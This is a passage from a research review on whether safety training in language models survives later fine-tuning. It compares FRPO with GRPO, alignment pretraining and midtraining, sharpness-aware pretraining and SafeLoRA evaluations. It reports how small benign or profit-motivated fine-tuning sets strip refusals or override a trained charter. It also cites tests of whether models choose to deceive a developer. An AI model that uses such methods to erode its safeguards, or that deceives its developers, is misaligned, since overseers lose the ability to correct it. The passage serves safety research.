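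Other evidence suggests that late data can do nearly as well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They then gave the models two-option questions about high-stakes situations, such as whether to deceive a developer. After chat training, a model trained on the documents throughout pre-training chose the bad option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of base-model training.

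Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rate of bad choices generally did not change. They take this as evidence that training on the documents is robust, but models not trained on the documents also kept their original rates. The fine-tuning also gave the models practice with the test's multiple-choice format. Still, a model's choices in such scenarios persisted after fine-tuning on almost 1.9 million harmless conversations, whereas 100 Alpaca examples removed most refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Safety in this broader sense may be less fragile than refusals.

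A large amount of earlier data doesn't guarantee durability either. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 190 million tokens about a charter of values. Fine-tuning on 45,000 tokens, about 4,200 times less data, overrode the charter by introducing a competing motive, maximising profit. That competing motive makes this a harsher test than most benign fine-tuning. The earlier training was also less effective when it only described a behaviour and gave no direct examples.

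### An objective that looks ahead to fine-tuning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed only the training objective and kept the stage, amount and variety of safety data fixed. They trained chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, rewarding safe answers to the harmful prompts and helpful answers to the harmless ones. They compared their method with GRPO, which raises the average reward and is the reinforcement learning method from the earlier dispute over on-policy training.

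Their own method, FRPO, instead raises the lowest average reward that any nearby model could have:

max_π min_Q E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from Q and KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ.

Here π is the model in training, Q is any model that later fine-tuning might produce, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the model before safety training. The KL divergence measures how far apart two models' predictions are. The limit ρ sets how far fine-tuning may move the model, and β sets how strongly safety training penalizes moving away from π_ref.

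Nobody could check every possible Q, but the worst one has a simple form. It shifts probability towards low-reward answers, in proportion to e^(−r/λ), where λ depends on ρ. Substituting this into the objective, and treating λ as a setting to choose, leaves

−λ log E[e^(−r(x, y)/λ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y now drawn from π.

A small λ puts more weight on the worst answers, and as λ grows without limit, FRPO becomes GRPO. Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.8, while another gets 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The second model scores higher under GRPO because its average reward is 0.9. With λ at 0.2, the first part of the FRPO objective is 0.8 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, so the first scores higher under FRPO.

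This is similar to a margin. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 5% of the time, fine-tuning has to shift its distribution of answers to that prompt by a KL divergence of at least 0.83 to raise the rate to 50%. If the rate starts at 0.1%, the minimum is 2.76. A short safety test could easily miss the difference between the two starting rates.

### Safety reward against distance

Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and plotted the safety reward against the per-token KL divergence from the model before fine-tuning. At very small divergences, GRPO had the higher reward, as expected of a method that maximises the average. At larger divergences, its reward fell below FRPO's. The curve was flattest with λ at 0.2 for both Mistral and Qwen.

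They also fine-tuned the Mistral models under 48 settings with different learning rates, datasets, numbers of epochs and use of LoRA. Most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, and FRPO kept more of its safety reward across this range. Beyond about 0.3, the models' helpfulness collapsed as well.

To check that FRPO hadn't simply made the model harder to teach, the researchers tested Mistral before and after an epoch of GSM8K. The table gives each score afterwards, with the change in points in brackets:

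| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4 (+6.9) | 53.7 (−1.3) | 37.2 (−2.4) | 23.2 (−5.5) |
| GRPO | 55.5 (+7.1) | 54.1 (−0.8) | 38.0 (+3.6) | 24.4 (−7.9) |
| FRPO | 56.2 (+7.5) | 54.2 (−1.0) | 37.0 (+0.4) | 24.4 (−6.7) |

The two safety-trained models learned maths equally well and ended with almost the same scores elsewhere, but the FRPO model lost its refusals much more slowly. Coding scores fell by about a quarter after GRPO and nearly as much after FRPO, so the protection did not extend to abilities the reward did not cover.

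In the GRPO row, refusals dropped sharply during fine-tuning, while the IFEval score rose by 3.6 points. That looks like safety eroding before instruction following, but Mistral's scores of 34 to 40 may be close to IFEval's floor, in which case the model had little instruction following to lose.

A higher learning rate, however, did more harm to helpfulness than to safety, at least in a model whose safety training was designed to last. When the researchers fine-tuned an FRPO-trained Mistral model on Alpaca at 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, its safety reward ended slightly lower, but its helpfulness score fell sharply.

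### Is the margin the cause?

Because both methods used the same prompts at the same stage, neither the timing nor the amount of data can explain FRPO's advantage. A larger margin could, but Sabbaghi and colleagues did not measure one directly, and one of their results fits the idea poorly. For large λ, the first part of the objective is approximately

average reward − variance of reward / (2λ),

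so FRPO should make rewards more consistent. Yet the standard deviation of the reward ended near 0.07 for every λ they report. The rare bad answers that matter most might hardly show up in this figure, so the result doesn't rule out a larger margin.

They also found that refusals lasted longer when a smaller β let safety training move the model further from its starting point. Ji and colleagues found roughly the reverse for supervised training, where models given more safe training lost the safe behaviour faster when they were then trained in the opposite direction. How long a behaviour lasts may therefore depend more on how it was trained than on how far the training moved the model.

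### The same treatment for other behaviours

These results show that content alone doesn't determine how long refusals last. Content could still matter, because refusals may be harder to preserve than other behaviours given the same training. Sabbaghi and colleagues applied FRPO to mathematics, which provides a useful parallel.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with either GRPO or FRPO, and both methods raised its MATH500 score from 56.6% to about 73%. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the models on 25,000 programming examples. The GRPO model's maths score fell to 42.3%, below the original 56.6%, while the FRPO model with λ at 2 fell to 64.5%. The two models did almost equally well at programming afterwards (62.5% and 62.4%).

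Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore left mathematical skill fragile too, and the same change of objective made it more durable. This is good evidence that safety and other trained behaviours are fragile for a shared reason. It can't show whether safety or mathematical skill erodes faster, because the researchers never put both through the same fine-tuning run.

General abilities from pre-training respond to a related method. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also work well:

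min_θ max_(‖ε‖ ≤ ρ) L(θ + ε),

where L is the pre-training loss at weights θ and ε is a small change to them. FRPO limits changes in the model's predictions, while this method limits changes in the weights. Watts and colleagues applied it to a language model with a billion parameters, OLMo-2-1B, for 50 billion tokens late in its training. The model then lost 31% less of its general ability when they fine-tuned it on maths, and 35% less on the Tulu 3 instructions, than a version trained as usual. Sabbaghi and colleagues added the same optimiser to GRPO and found that it also preserved safety better than GRPO alone, though less well than FRPO.

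Watts and colleagues found that small models trained with the usual optimiser became more sensitive to fine-tuning the longer they were pre-trained. This is further evidence that training on more data does not necessarily protect a model from the effects of fine-tuning.

The evidence on personas is less direct. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained chat models to adopt eleven personas. Some models learned only from answers in character, while others also trained on introspective text about the character. The trained models were then prompted to continue conversations that began with an answer from the original model. A classifier recognised the intended persona more reliably in the models that had also trained on introspective text, with scores of 0.86 to 0.95 against 0.66 to 0.84. More varied training therefore seems to strengthen a behaviour unrelated to safety, but this test measured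 resistance to pressure within a conversation, which may not predict how well the behaviour survives new training.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted internal directions for personality traits from early checkpoints of a base model, and found that pushing the finished chat model along them still produced the traits. Like the harmfulness probes, this shows that early information can persist through later training, but not that the model would display the traits without being pushed.

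### Inconsistent tests of safety-preserving methods

Most methods for protecting safety act during fine-tuning or just after it, and researchers test them in very different ways. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, from the National Research Council of Canada, compares the published tests of two popular methods, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. The tests differ in the layers trained, the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge. The paper argues that researchers should choose settings for good performance on the new task, as a customer would, and only then compare safety.

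They did this for SafeLoRA with four Llama and Qwen chat models, using 1,840 harmful questions. SafeLoRA treats the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's as a safety subspace, and projects an update onto that subspace when the update departs too far from it. The team picked the most accurate LoRA checkpoint and two SafeLoRA checkpoints, the safest and the most accurate. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the share of answers judged harmful, both in per cent.

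| Model and data | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 84.8 / 4.5 | 85.9 / 5.8 |

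For Llama on GSM8K, SafeLoRA removed either most of the gain in maths or almost none of it, depending on the checkpoint. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, it made the model less accurate and less safe. In the second row, plain LoRA training made the model much safer than the original by this measure.

The last row is misleading. ARC is a multiple-choice science test, and models trained on it often answered safety questions with a single letter. The automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so incoherent answers probably account for much of the 48.7%. SafeLoRA may have helped there mainly by preserving the model's ability to write sentences.

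The results also depend on when the models are tested. Harmfulness generally rose over the first epoch or two and then fell, while accuracy was usually highest at the end of five epochs. Sam and colleagues tested their models after one epoch of GSM8K, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did in their main comparisons, so both may have measured harmfulness near its peak.

The comparison of FRPO with GRPO stands up fairly well to this criticism, because the models were trained on the same safety data and the researchers checked accuracy and varied the fine-tuning settings. The comparisons with other published methods are less reliable. A Llama model trained to produce incoherent text in response to unsafe requests beat FRPO after fine-tuning on GSM8K, but refused less often than FRPO after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Another model scored well on harmfulness after fine-tuning on GSM8K only because its helpfulness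 had collapsed.

The safety pre-training result is less certain to hold for other datasets, since Maini and colleagues fine-tuned only on GSM8K. The gap between 38.8% and 20.0% might be quite different after fine-tuning on Alpaca, which usually weakens refusals more than maths data does.
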